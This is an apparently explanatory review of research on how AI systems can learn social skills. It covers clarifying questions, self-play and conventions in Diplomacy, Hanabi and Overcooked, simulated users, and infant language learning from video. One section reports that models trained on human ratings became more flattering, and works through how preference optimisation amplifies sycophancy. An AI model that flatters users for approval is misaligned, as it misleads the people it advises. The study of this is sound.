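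Learning to ask for help was harder, because without examples the students discovered only slowly that asking questions was useful. Cook and colleagues therefore first trained the model to imitate conversations into which they had inserted good questions. Feedback, through reinforcement learning, then preserved the habit and made it more effective. On the gradually revealed problems, the resulting model was over five times as likely to ask a clarifying question as the original model.

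In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a stronger model. They first found that GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models left many hard problems unsolved after several rounds of comments. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept giving the same wrong answer despite precise corrections. After training, Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult mathematics test. Developers have since released much more capable models, which may use comments better.

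The trained Flash also improved at other tasks that take several turns. Its average across ten of them rose from 46.9 to 51.7, although its scores fell slightly on code editing and word chaining. It gained 19 points at sorting words into hidden groups, but only 3.2 at finding out a user's preferences and 0.3 at recommending films, the two tasks closest to social skill. A mathematics teacher can base comments on a correct answer, but a model has to learn a person's taste in films from that person.

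### Learning what to ask people

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to find out what people want. They define the value of a question as how much better an assistant can expect to do after hearing the answer than by acting on what it already knows. If someone asks for a picture of a family at breakfast, asking what wood the table is made of has little value unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

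For each training example, the researchers took a detailed description of an image, removed some details and turned the rest into a short request. A simulated user who knew the full description answered the assistant's questions but volunteered nothing. The reward was the share of the missing details that the assistant recovered. An assistant that recovered three of four equally important details would get a reward of 0.75.

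The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people in 456 sessions. Compared with the untrained version, it asked fewer questions, took less time and helped people produce pictures that matched their target images more closely. This is good evidence that a skill learned on simulated people can work on real ones. However, people with a target image in front of them know what they want, while the host's sister may not know whether she minds being teased until someone teases her.

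*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated users fail to reproduce the variety of real people, and that assistants trained on them adapt poorly to kinds of users the simulations underrepresent.

An earlier system learned directly from strangers' reactions. *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that commented on Instagram photos with questions, such as what kind of dessert a picture showed. It received one reward for asking about things it couldn't yet recognise and another for asking questions people were likely to answer. Over eight months and 236,000 interactions, its performance at recognising new visual information improved by 112%.

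Both rewards were necessary. Versions with only one either stopped getting answers or soon stopped learning. Ignoring a question is also a form of feedback, and the program learned a norm from people's silence that nobody had to write down for it.

### How raters teach flattery

A model trained on raters' feedback learns whatever else they happen to like. People tend to enjoy hearing that they are right, so the model can learn to agree with them.

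Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with real users in *PRISM-X*. In an earlier study, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated replies from language models in 2023. The researchers trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on everyone's ratings together and another that also took account of who had given each rating. Two years after the ratings were collected, 530 of the raters talked to both versions and to the original model, without knowing which was which.

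On a scale of 0 to 100, raters scored the model trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points higher than the original, and the personalised model 5.8 points higher. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what people in general like, and tailoring the model to the individual added only about 1.5 points.

Training also made the models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend. On ten-point scales applied by another model, flattery rose by 0.50 and friend-like behaviour by 0.63. Specificity rose by 0.46, meaning the models gave more concrete advice and fewer platitudes. People gave higher ratings for all three traits. With the other traits and conversation length held constant, each extra point of flattery went with 2.25 more points in the ratings, and each extra point of specificity with 4.88.

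Multiplying these figures suggests that the trained models gained about 1.1 points from flattery and about 2.2 from specificity. This estimate is rough because the figures are correlations, but it suggests that the models learned something useful from the ratings as well as learning to flatter.

Direct preference optimisation can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in a model, as its mathematics shows. The method trains the model on pairs of replies, using a person's choice of the better reply in each pair. Suppose that one reply in each pair agrees with the user, the other disagrees, and they are otherwise equally good. Let *d* be how much training has raised the logarithm of the odds of agreeing. The penalty is −log σ(β*d*) when the rater prefers agreement and −log σ(−β*d*) otherwise, where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and β controls how far the model may move from its starting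 point.

If raters prefer agreement 55% of the time, the average penalty is lowest when σ(β*d*) = 0.55, so β*d* = ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, a common setting, *d* is 2 and the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A model that agreed half the time would then agree 88% of the time. Kirk and colleagues measured a much smaller change, possibly because real training usually stops well short of this point and real replies differ in many other ways.

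Replacing human raters with models doesn't solve the problem. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, and these simulated participants favoured flattery about as much as the real ones did. On average they ranked the models in the right order, but they were poor at predicting individual preferences. After holding their own conversations, they picked the real person's favourite of four models 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own scores and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

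Klissarov and colleagues ask whether training a model to accept correction from comments might also make it more sycophantic. In their experiments the teacher always knew the right answer, so training did little to teach the student when to reject a correction. Users are often wrong, and a socially skilled adviser must tell a fair correction from a mistaken one.

### Results that take weeks to appear

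Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study talked to the models for at least two minutes, or about five turns, before giving their final ratings. The researchers worry that flattery and friend-like behaviour may harm people in the long run, but ratings of such short conversations can't show whether they do. For example, someone who enjoys hearing that a quarrel was entirely their friend's fault may rate the conversation highly, then lose the friend a month later.

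*Sotopia-RL* shows that delay matters even within one conversation, because reinforcement learning gave no benefit when lines were scored before their consequences were known. Some training methods also give later results less weight. Cook and colleagues multiplied the reward by 0.7 for each extra turn a student needed, which makes sense when the goal is to solve a problem quickly. With the same discount, a result thirty turns away would count about one forty-thousandth as much as an immediate one.

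Developers could instead ask people a month later how things had turned out and reward the model accordingly. They could follow thousands of people at once, but so much else happens in a month that the effect of one conversation would be hard to detect. If good advice raised the chance of a friendship surviving from 60% to 62%, developers would need more than 9,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards.

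Short-term ratings can still teach long-term skills if raters can foresee the consequences. An experienced counsellor, for example, may recognise advice that feels good now but will do damage later. *SAVOIR* simulates the rest of a conversation, but a simulation can show what happens to a friendship after a month only if the underlying model can already predict how friendships develop.

Memoirs, letters and novels may be a better source here than a rating at the end of a five-turn conversation, because they follow people for years and often describe how a small kindness or insult turned out. They have the same weakness as the records of apologies, since people who give good advice may also have friendships that would have survived anyway.

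## Can an isolated system practise on copies of itself?

An isolated system has nobody to talk to, but it can practise on a copy of itself, which is called self-play. Copies don't tire and they answer at machine speed, so the system no longer has to wait for people. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker, and some of these programs learned without any records of human games.

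Chess, Go and two-player poker are games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If such a game favours neither side, there is a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. In rock paper scissors, the strategy is to pick at random, with an equal chance of each move. A system can find such a strategy by playing a copy of itself. If it plays rock too often, the copy learns to answer with paper, and the system has to change. Copies can in principle find any weakness that a human could exploit, so the system doesn't need to know anything about people.

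The guarantee is only that a player won't lose on average. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random wins only about a third of the rounds, even against a person who always plays rock. The guarantee also doesn't apply when both sides gain by understanding each other, as they do in most of social life.

### Two signals, two codes

Suppose one guest at a dinner can see whether the host is tired, and another has to decide whether to suggest leaving. The first guest can cough or tap a glass, and both score a point if the second guest chooses correctly. A cough could mean "leave" and a tap "stay", or the reverse, and either code works perfectly. Two copies of a system practising together will settle on one of these codes by chance and then score every time.

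If guests from separately trained pairs then meet, half the time they share a code and are always right. Otherwise they have opposite codes and are always wrong. They average half a point, which the second guest could get by tossing a coin. More practice beforehand wouldn't help, because each pair already had a perfect score. With five signals for five messages there are 120 possible codes, and strangers understand one message in five on average.

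*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports 30 runs of self-play in a tiny signalling game. The runs settled on different conventions, and agents from separate runs failed when paired with each other.

A convention, in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, is a self-sustaining regularity that settles which of several workable options people use. One recording of guests fetching their coats after a cough would show the code at the dinner. Passive data can therefore reveal a convention that no amount of practice among copies could.

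### From two signals to Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and they need temporary allies to make progress. All players give their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the version without talking, each would-be ally has to guess which attack the other expects.

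In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to ally with, DORA averaged 78% against top human players after a correction for luck. In the seven-player version, one DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, when equal players would average 14.3%. One SearchBot did even worse against six DORAs, scoring 1.1%.

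The researchers also trained a second DORA from a different random start. Each version scored badly among six copies of the other (3.2% and 7.5%), as the theory of conventions would predict. But an agent that began with networks trained on human games, and kept choosing its practice moves from a list of human-like moves, scored 36.3% against the six SearchBots.

A human starting point isn't enough by itself, because self-play can drift away from it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore penalised the system throughout training for straying from an imitation of human play. In simplified form, the chance of choosing move *a* is proportional to

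τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where τ(*a*) is how often people choose the move, *Q*(*a*) is the score it is expected to bring, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, but the second is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1, the system chooses the second move 23% of the time. With λ = 0.01 it does so more than 99.9% of the time. If the two moves are worth the same, the system simply follows the human frequencies, whatever λ is. The recordings thus decide between equally good conventions, and practice improves the moves where one option really is better.

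The resulting agent, Diplodocus, modelled other players as staying close to human habits but could depart further from those habits in its own play. Two versions entered a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people. Their average scores were 27% and 26%, compared with 13% for DORA. DORA's score was close to an equal share, which is respectable for a system that had never seen a human game, but it ranked only 32nd of 43 on a rating that adjusted for the strength of opponents and starting positions.

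*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) added conversation. Its agent, Cicero, used a language model trained further on messages from about 40,000 human games. A planning system trained by self-play, with a similar penalty, chose moves for Cicero and its ally. The language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose players weren't told they faced an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

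Cicero's conversation contributed less to its score than it might seem. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, varying the messages that some of them could send. Copies sending the best kind of message gained about 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count towards winning) than copies sending random messages from old games. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero won nearly all of two dozen further games with humans, but people could reliably tell which player it was, and it was less persuasive than they were. It also planned its messages around the current turn and had no model of how they might affect a relationship later. Cicero is good evidence that recordings can keep self-play compatible with people, but weaker evidence that combining the two teaches negotiation.

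### Practising for strangers

If copies agree too easily, developers can make the practice partners less alike. This approach matters for an isolated system because it needs no human data.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains one method with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Copies that practise together settle on one of the nine, but two strangers who have each practised separately with their own copies match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The sensible choice is the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

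Other-play finds such choices by randomly relabelling whatever is interchangeable, so a system's practice partner sees the nine levers in a different order each time. The two can then no longer coordinate through a private agreement to pick "the third lever".

Hu and colleagues tested self-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards in order for up to 25 points. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but 2.52 with separately trained ones. When the researchers shuffled the colours during practice, the average with separately trained partners rose to 15.32.

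They then had 20 members of a board game club play with two agents. People averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with separately trained versions of itself, so its success with other machines poorly predicted its success with people. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2010 exchange's idea of letting learners practise on adult-level AIs.

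Other-play teaches a system to manage without arbitrary conventions, but it can't teach the system which ones people use. If everyone happened to pull the third lever, the system would still choose the tenth. In the dinner game, where nothing distinguishes a cough from a tap, it could only guess.

People who play Hanabi rely heavily on such conventions. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often a played card should fail if the player knew only the literal meaning of the hints and which cards were visible. If the card is equally likely to be any of eight possibilities, three of them playable, the chance of failure is 62.5%. Human pairs' cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than calculated, so the players apparently read more into the hints than their literal meaning. Many of these players used a website whose community publishes its conventions,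 so casual players would probably show a smaller gap.

The gap was 16.4 points when people played with AI partners, but its size depended on the partner. The cards people played failed 34.4% of the time with a program that gave informative hints without choosing them to prompt a particular action. With programs that did choose hints to prompt an action, the failure rate was as low as 14.4%, though the literal risk was similar. People seem to look for the intention behind a hint even when there isn't one.

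An isolated system could learn published conventions by reading them. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents receive written Hanabi conventions and must write a player that works with partners built independently from the same conventions. The instructions include a warning that the version with the highest self-play score isn't necessarily the best.

Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, gives a more encouraging result for practice without human data. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained without such data did very well together but drastically worse with a program that imitated people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a remedy called fictitious co-play:

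1. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that different agents could settle on different habits.
2. They saved each one at the start, halfway through and at the end of its training, which gave 96 partners ranging from hopeless to expert.
3. They trained a new agent to cook well with all of them. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

Training with unskilled partners was essential. When paired with an imitation of a human player, the new agent helped deliver 10.6 dishes per game, but only 4.7 if it had practised solely with fully trained agents. In a study with 114 people, it scored higher than agents trained by ordinary self-play and those trained with an imitation of humans, and people preferred it as a partner.

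The model that imitated humans was a weak competitor because it learned from only five recorded games per kitchen. Even so, the result shows that a system can become a better partner for people by practising with varied machines. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) extended the idea by training partners to have clashing habits. Its agent scored higher on average with people than an expert human partner did.

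But variety helps only if it includes what people actually do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Every partner in fictitious co-play learned to make onion soup because it earned more points. When a human who disliked onions started on tomato soup, the agent trained with these partners spoiled it. The partners differed in skill and habits, but all were trained only to earn points.

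There are also only a few sensible ways to share the work in a kitchen, so 32 agents may cover most of them. But ten signals can be matched to ten messages in more than 3.6 million ways, and no developer could cover a human language by training random partners.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

A language model has learned human conventions from text, so it doesn't have to discover English by chance. An isolated system could therefore practise on a model playing a customer, a friend or an offended guest. Whether this works depends on how closely the model behaves like a person.

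Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight. They combined measures of conversation, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

The score for each conversational habit is twice the smaller of the two rates, divided by their sum. If real customers used angry words in 10% of messages and simulated ones in 2%, the score for anger would be 2 × 2 / 12, or 33 out of 100. The simulators did worst on communication style. They were too polite and too alike, and they gave all their information at the start. When the assistant made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas real customers objected. Zhou and colleagues call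 this an "easy mode", because assistants succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones.

The simulators also rated the assistant too highly. GPT-5.1 overrated how human it seemed by 55% of the scale. The people in the study were only playing customers, so the simulators may differ even more from someone who has really missed a flight. Newer models may do better, but more capable models were not reliably more faithful simulators.

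The problem extends beyond customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between real and simulated users. The simulators missed some real patterns of behaviour and produced others that real users don't show. Combining two simulators with different strengths was a first step towards closing the gap.

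Practice with an imperfect simulation can still help. The assistant that Pranav M R and colleagues trained on simulated users became better at finding out what pictures real people wanted. Those simulated users only had to answer questions about a known image, which a language model can do accurately. A system learning to calm angry customers would need simulated anger that rises and subsides as real anger does, and the simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study showed too little anger.

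### Populations that learn from each other

Humans learn in groups as well as in pairs. They watch what works for others and copy it, so an isolated system might run a whole society of models that do the same. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) tested whether language models can benefit from each other this way. The tasks involved no interaction with people, so the results concern learning from peers, not social skill in general.

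In the first experiment, ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with different average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could look at what another had just chosen and earned. Agents following a simple hand-designed rule earned more when they could do this. Agents run by three language models did not clearly earn more, and they earned 30% to 52% less per token used. When agents run by one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B, copied an option, it was better than the agent's own best discovery 93% of the time, but the agents soon crowded onto the same few options and stopped trying others.

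In the second experiment, groups of five agents wrote instructions for themselves, tested them on tasks, and could copy and revise each other's versions. One model improved sooner with access to its peers, and another used a third fewer tokens while learning. But neither model did clearly better in groups than alone for the same number of tokens. By the end, the five sets of instructions in a group typically descended from one or two original revisions, compared with about five among agents working alone.

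This loss of variety is a problem for a society of models meant to stand in for humanity. Fictitious co-play worked because its partners had developed separately, whereas models that copy each other become more alike. Jha and colleagues' agents also had tasks whose answers a program could check, while isolated agents practising conversation would have only each other's judgements of whether a condolence was kind.

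### What practice cannot correct

The simulated people in the quarrel example forgave 78% of apologies. A system that practised on them would never find out that apologising made no difference, however long it practised.

The same limit applies to any simulation built only from recordings. Two groups of people could leave identical recordings but react differently to something that nobody in the recordings tried. An isolated system would build the same simulation of both groups, practise in the same way and acquire the same habits. If the groups need different treatment, those habits must be wrong for at least one of them. Practice can help the system use what the simulation contains, but it can't correct what the simulation gets wrong about people. Chess programs avoid this limit because the rules of chess are known exactly, and their practice games follow the same rules as real ones.

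An isolated system can still improve a good deal within this limit. It can set some recordings aside, compare its simulated people with them, and correct any errors it finds. It can also work out consequences that no writer spelled out, as Diplodocus did when it found stronger moves than those of the people it had learned from. Its remaining errors involve reactions that the recordings don't show or that it failed to learn from them.

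For those, it can practise with many different simulated people instead of one best guess. Some would enjoy being teased, some would hate it, and some would hate it but laugh politely. A system that had to get on with all of them would learn to try a mild joke first and watch the reaction. It still wouldn't know how the host's sister felt about teasing, but it would have practised finding out.

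## What can children learn by watching and listening, and what takes a partner?

Children are the closest human comparison to a system that learns from recordings, because researchers can teach some in person and show others a film of the same teacher. Most of these experiments test speech sounds, words or simple actions, so they are only indirect evidence about social skill.

### Five hours of Mandarin

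Young babies can tell apart the sounds of any language, but between six and twelve months they get much worse at this for foreign languages. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether a few hours of Mandarin could reverse the decline in American babies, and whether the speaker had to be in the room.

The babies came from English-speaking homes and were about nine months old. They attended twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks, five hours in all. In the live sessions, a native speaker sat about a metre away, read from children's books and played with toys, often making eye contact and using the babies' names. One group heard Mandarin and a control group heard English. In a second experiment, two more groups heard Mandarin from DVDs, one with picture and sound and the other with sound only. The DVDs showed the same four speakers with the same books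 and toys, and the camera angle made them seem to look at the baby.

Afterwards, each baby heard one Mandarin syllable repeated, and sometimes it changed to a similar syllable that English speakers find hard to tell from the first. The babies had learned that turning their heads when the sound changed would let them see a mechanical toy. The score is the average of how often a baby turned at a change and how often it stayed still when nothing changed, so guessing gives 50%. Babies who had met Mandarin speakers scored 65.7%, about the same as babies raised in Taiwan, and the English group scored 56.7%. Neither DVD group did better than the English group.

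The DVDs contained at least as much information as the live sessions. The babies heard about 50,000 syllables on DVD, of which about 7%, or roughly 3,500, were the two test syllables. Live, they heard about 33,000, of which about 6.5%, or roughly 2,200, were the test syllables. Kuhl and colleagues also cite computer models that learned sound categories from speech, and learned them better from the exaggerated speech that adults use with babies. So the DVDs probably contained the information a learner needed, but these babies couldn't use it.

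The study was small, with ten babies completing the live Mandarin sessions and 28 the DVD sessions. The researchers assigned babies at random only within each experiment, so the comparison between live speakers and DVDs is weaker than it looks.

Later work supports part of the result. Conboy, Brooks and colleagues (2015), in *Social Interaction in Infants’ Learning of Second-Language Phonetics*, studied 17 American babies who had twelve sessions with live Spanish speakers. Brain responses showed that the babies, as a group, had learned to tell two Spanish speech sounds apart. Those who looked back and forth more between the speaker's face and a new toy had learned more. But the study had no video group, and babies who follow other people's attention well may also learn faster for other reasons.

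Babies can reverse similar declines without a partner. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes a study in which babies aged eight to ten months regained their sensitivity to differences between faces of another race after watching daily videos for three weeks. In another study, one-year-olds regained their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD that played at home while their parents went about their routines. Babies can also learn speech sounds from a minute or two of isolated syllables with nobody present. A partner may matter more for natural speech, where babies have to pick out the relevant differences from thousands of others.

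### A boy who learned English from television

*Language learning with restricted input* (Sachs, Bard and Johnson, 1981) described two hearing brothers with deaf parents. Their mother cared for them almost entirely alone and neither spoke nor signed to them. The older boy, known as Jim, had heard English on television and briefly at nursery school. At three years and nine months, he was behind other children his age in speech and put sentences together in unusual ways.

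Adults then began talking with him. Five months later, the unusual sentence patterns had disappeared. Later, his everyday speech and schoolwork were normal, though tests still found some weaknesses in his language. His brother, who was 20 months old and not speaking at the start, learned language normally with Jim as a model.

Jim's case suggests that a child can learn a fair amount of English mainly from television, but a single case can't show which part of the adults' help made the difference. They answered him, but they also gave him more English and could talk about things in front of him. He was also five months older, though years of growing up with television hadn't removed the odd patterns. His mother didn't sign to him either, so he lacked far more than English conversation.

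Jim's trouble with grammar is also poor evidence about machines, because grammar is one of the first things that language models such as OLMo 2 learn from text.

### How much do children lose by learning from a screen?

Young children tend to learn less from video than from a person, which psychologists call the video deficit. *Learning from video* (Strouse and Samson, 2021) combined 122 comparisons from 59 reports on children up to age six. *Video deficit*, a description of the dataset, lists 3,004 participants. The average gap was about half a standard deviation. If children taught by video scored at the 50th percentile, children taught in person would score at the 69th (Education Week, 2020).

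The table shows how the gap varies. The last column applies the same conversion to each gap.

| Studies | Gap in standard deviations | 95% range | Percentile for in-person teaching if video is at the 50th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children under 3 | 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.77 | 74th |
| Children of 3 and over | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.50 | 60th |
| Language | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.41 | 61st |
| Copying actions | 0.58 | 0.41 to 0.76 | 72nd |
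| Finding a hidden object | 1.00 | 0.60 to 1.40 | 84th |

These figures mean that children learn less from video, though they may still learn something. The figures may also be too high, because Strouse and Samson found signs that studies with large gaps were more likely to be published. The famous Mandarin result is far from typical. Its gap of 1.39 standard deviations, with a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 2.3, is the largest of any language study in their analysis.

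Few of the studies are about dealing with people. In one, five-year-olds who learned from a video how to respond to a would-be abductor did 0.59 standard deviations worse in a staged test than children who learned in person. In another, children watched a scene live or on video and then answered a question about a false belief. There was no real gap between live and video at about four and a half, but nearly a year later there was a gap of 0.64 standard deviations. Both studies were small, so they are only weak evidence that the deficit from video may last longer for social matters.

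According to *Effects of screen exposure on young children’s cognitive development* (2022), the deficit is absent at six months, when infants copy actions equally well from a video and from a person, but by twelve months they need twice as many demonstrations on video. Part of the problem is memory. *Sleep and Selective Memory Consolidation in Infants* (2025) reports that 15-month-olds could copy actions immediately after a video but not a day later, whereas they still remembered actions they had seen in person.

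Young children learn more from a screen when a parent helps, but still less than from live teaching. In *2-Year-Olds Learning From 2D Media With and Without Parental Support* (2021), two-year-olds who had a parent's help with a tablet did 0.74 standard deviations worse than children taught live, even though the tablet showed each action three times instead of twice.

Older children learn words from recordings fairly easily. *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development* (2024) describes many experiments in which children between three and eleven learned target words from videos. *I'm Doing Better on My Own* found that company can even hinder adults' vocabulary learning. The strongest evidence that humans need a partner therefore comes from the first three years of life.

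### When the person on the screen answers

Unlike a live teacher, a recording is on a screen and doesn't respond. To separate the effects of these two differences, Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff taught new verbs to 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months in 2014. An adult taught some toddlers in person and others by video call. The rest watched a recording of the adult talking to a different child, so the adult's questions and pauses didn't fit what the viewer was doing. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* and *Look Who's Talking NOW!* both describe the experiment.

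In the test, two actions appeared side by side on a screen, and the researchers measured how much each toddler looked at the one that matched the verb. Toddlers in the live and video-call groups had learned the verbs, but those who saw the recording hadn't. Both video groups saw a flat picture, so flatness alone can't explain why the recording didn't work. The researchers concluded that the difference came from contingent responses, whose timing and content depend on what the child has just done. Temple University's *Children learn best during real-time interaction, new study finds* adds that such responses can work even through a screen.

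A larger study, *Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018), tested whether 176 toddlers could learn a word from a speaker who was either in the room or on video, and who either responded to them or didn't. The toddlers did not reliably learn the word from a speaker on video who responded to them.

The figures in Strouse and Samson's supplement to *Learning From Video* also suggest that video lacks more than responsiveness. In five comparisons, the person on the screen could respond to the child in real time. Children taught this way still did an average of 0.22 standard deviations worse than those taught in person, close to the 0.27 for language studies in general. Responsiveness may still help some children, since results vary across the five comparisons and each is too small to be conclusive.

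By preschool age, children may be able to learn from a recording as long as it seems responsive. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* (2020) found that children learned as much from a story when the reader only appeared to interact with them as when the reader really did.

### Speech meant for somebody else

The experiments so far mostly involve children whose parents talk to them a lot. In many communities adults rarely talk to babies, yet the children reach the basic milestones of language at similar ages. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) cites a study in which toddlers in Chicago were spoken to directly 605 times an hour, compared with 55 times for toddlers in a Yucatec Mayan village in Mexico. Another study found that 91% of the speech around children on Rossel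 Island in Papua New Guinea was meant for someone else.

Foushee and Srinivasan worked with Tseltal Mayan families in Chiapas, in southern Mexico, where mothers carry their babies on their backs for most of the day. In each hour, people there speak to children under three for less than four minutes, but the children can overhear about 21 minutes of other talk. When adults do speak to babies, they often just tell them to go to sleep or not to cry.

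In the first experiment, 21 babies averaging eleven months old sat on their mothers' laps in front of two pictures. The mother kept her eyes closed and repeated a sentence she heard through headphones, such as "Look at the sheep." A baby's score was the share of time it looked at a picture when its mother named it, minus the share when she named the other one. A baby that looked at the sheep 56% of the time after hearing "sheep" and 44% after hearing the other word would score 0.12. The average was 0.11, and 17 of the 21 babies scored above zero. Tseltal babies aged 10 to 13 months scored 0.13, while American babies of that age scored about 0.06 in an earlier study with a similar test.

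The babies might have learned these nouns from the few minutes of speech addressed to them. The second experiment therefore used respectful greetings that Tseltal adults choose according to each other's sex and age, and never say to babies. The mothers said a greeting while the babies looked at two faces, such as an old woman's and a young man's. The babies tended to look at the face that matched the greeting. Children of about a year old may therefore have learned a little etiquette entirely by overhearing it. This fits the idea that norms are the easiest part of social skill to learn from passive data.

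The evidence is weaker for the greetings than for the nouns. Only 15 babies provided enough data for the simplest analysis, and their average score of 0.14 was not statistically significant. An analysis that used more of the trials found a clear effect, but it counted looking time in slices of 20 milliseconds, and successive slices of the same glance are far from independent.

Overhearing also differs from watching a recording, because a Tseltal baby peering over its mother's shoulder can look around, and the conversation often concerns people and things that are present. But the speakers don't adapt what they say to the baby. If babies learn what words mean from such talk, they don't strictly need a partner who responds to them to do so.

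In laboratory studies, children can learn a new word by age two from watching one person teach it to another. In one study in Strouse and Samson's analysis, two-and-a-half-year-olds who watched others interact learned just as well from video as in person. Foushee and Srinivasan warn that most such experiments make overhearing easy, because the speaker repeats and stresses a single word and often points at the object, and the child has little else to pay attention to.

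Researchers have found that children who hear more speech addressed to them later have larger vocabularies, but no study has found the same for overheard speech. One of the studies that found this difference compared Chicago with the Yucatec village. Children could therefore learn from overheard speech but learn faster from speech addressed to them.

Foushee and Srinivasan suggest that children may adapt to how their community talks. Children whose parents constantly direct their attention may learn to ignore talk that isn't for them, while children whom adults rarely address may become good at listening in. If so, the American babies in the Mandarin study could have failed partly because they had learned that speech worth hearing comes from someone who looks at them and responds. Nobody has tested this by playing the same recordings to Tseltal babies.

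### Would a machine need a partner for the same reasons?

One explanation for the video deficit is that children find it hard to connect a flat image with the real world. A screen lacks depth, is dimmer than a real scene and fills less of a child's view. This difficulty would explain why the deficit is largest when a child must watch someone hide a toy on screen and then look for it in a room. In *Mirror, Peephole and Video* (2020), none of the two-year-olds seemed to mistake a monitor that researchers had fitted into an opening for a window, and several touched it or tried to swipe it.

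A language model that learns from text and answers in text doesn't have this problem. A robot that learns from films does, because its cameras will show it scenes from angles and in lighting that the films may lack. More varied recordings, or practice at moving around in a room, could solve the problem without anyone talking to the robot.

Attention and motivation may also explain part of the deficit. On a five-point scale of attention, the babies in the Mandarin study averaged 3.5 with a live speaker, 2.8 with the film and 1.5 with sound alone. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) describes a study in which babies learned more from a foreign-language video when another baby was there, although that baby presumably knew no more of the language than they did. In the report, Patricia Kuhl argued that company makes babies more alert and more eager to learn.

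But general attention can't be the whole explanation. Babies who watched the film paid much more attention than those who only heard the sound, yet learned no more. Babies' overall attentiveness was also unrelated to how much they learned in the Mandarin study.

Machines largely avoid the problem of boredom, because pretraining makes a model predict every token, whether or not a person would find the text interesting. A baby has to pick out what matters from everything around it, and newborns' preferences for faces and voices may help. Developers can make some of that choice for a model by selecting its training data.

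A partner also shows what they are talking about. The live Mandarin speakers often looked at the picture or toy they were naming, and the babies followed their gaze. Kuhl and colleagues suggest this may help a baby pick words out of a stream of speech. The babies who looked back and forth between the Spanish speakers and the toys may have benefited in the same way.

A machine needs this kind of information too, but can get it without a partner. Video shows where people look and point, and a system can use those cues by watching one person teach another. Text leaves out most of these cues, though it often names the thing under discussion. Training models on footage from a camera worn by a child tests how much they can learn from such recordings.

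A partner's response shows a child that the speech is meant for them and worth listening to, which a model in pretraining doesn't need to know. It also gives the child information that fits what they have just done. For example, if a toddler points at a fox and says "dog", a parent can say "fox" at once. *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning* (2023) points out that the faces in screen-based studies almost never adapt to a baby's gaze, smiles or babbling, so these studies leave out both the cue to listen and the information fitted to the child's behavior.

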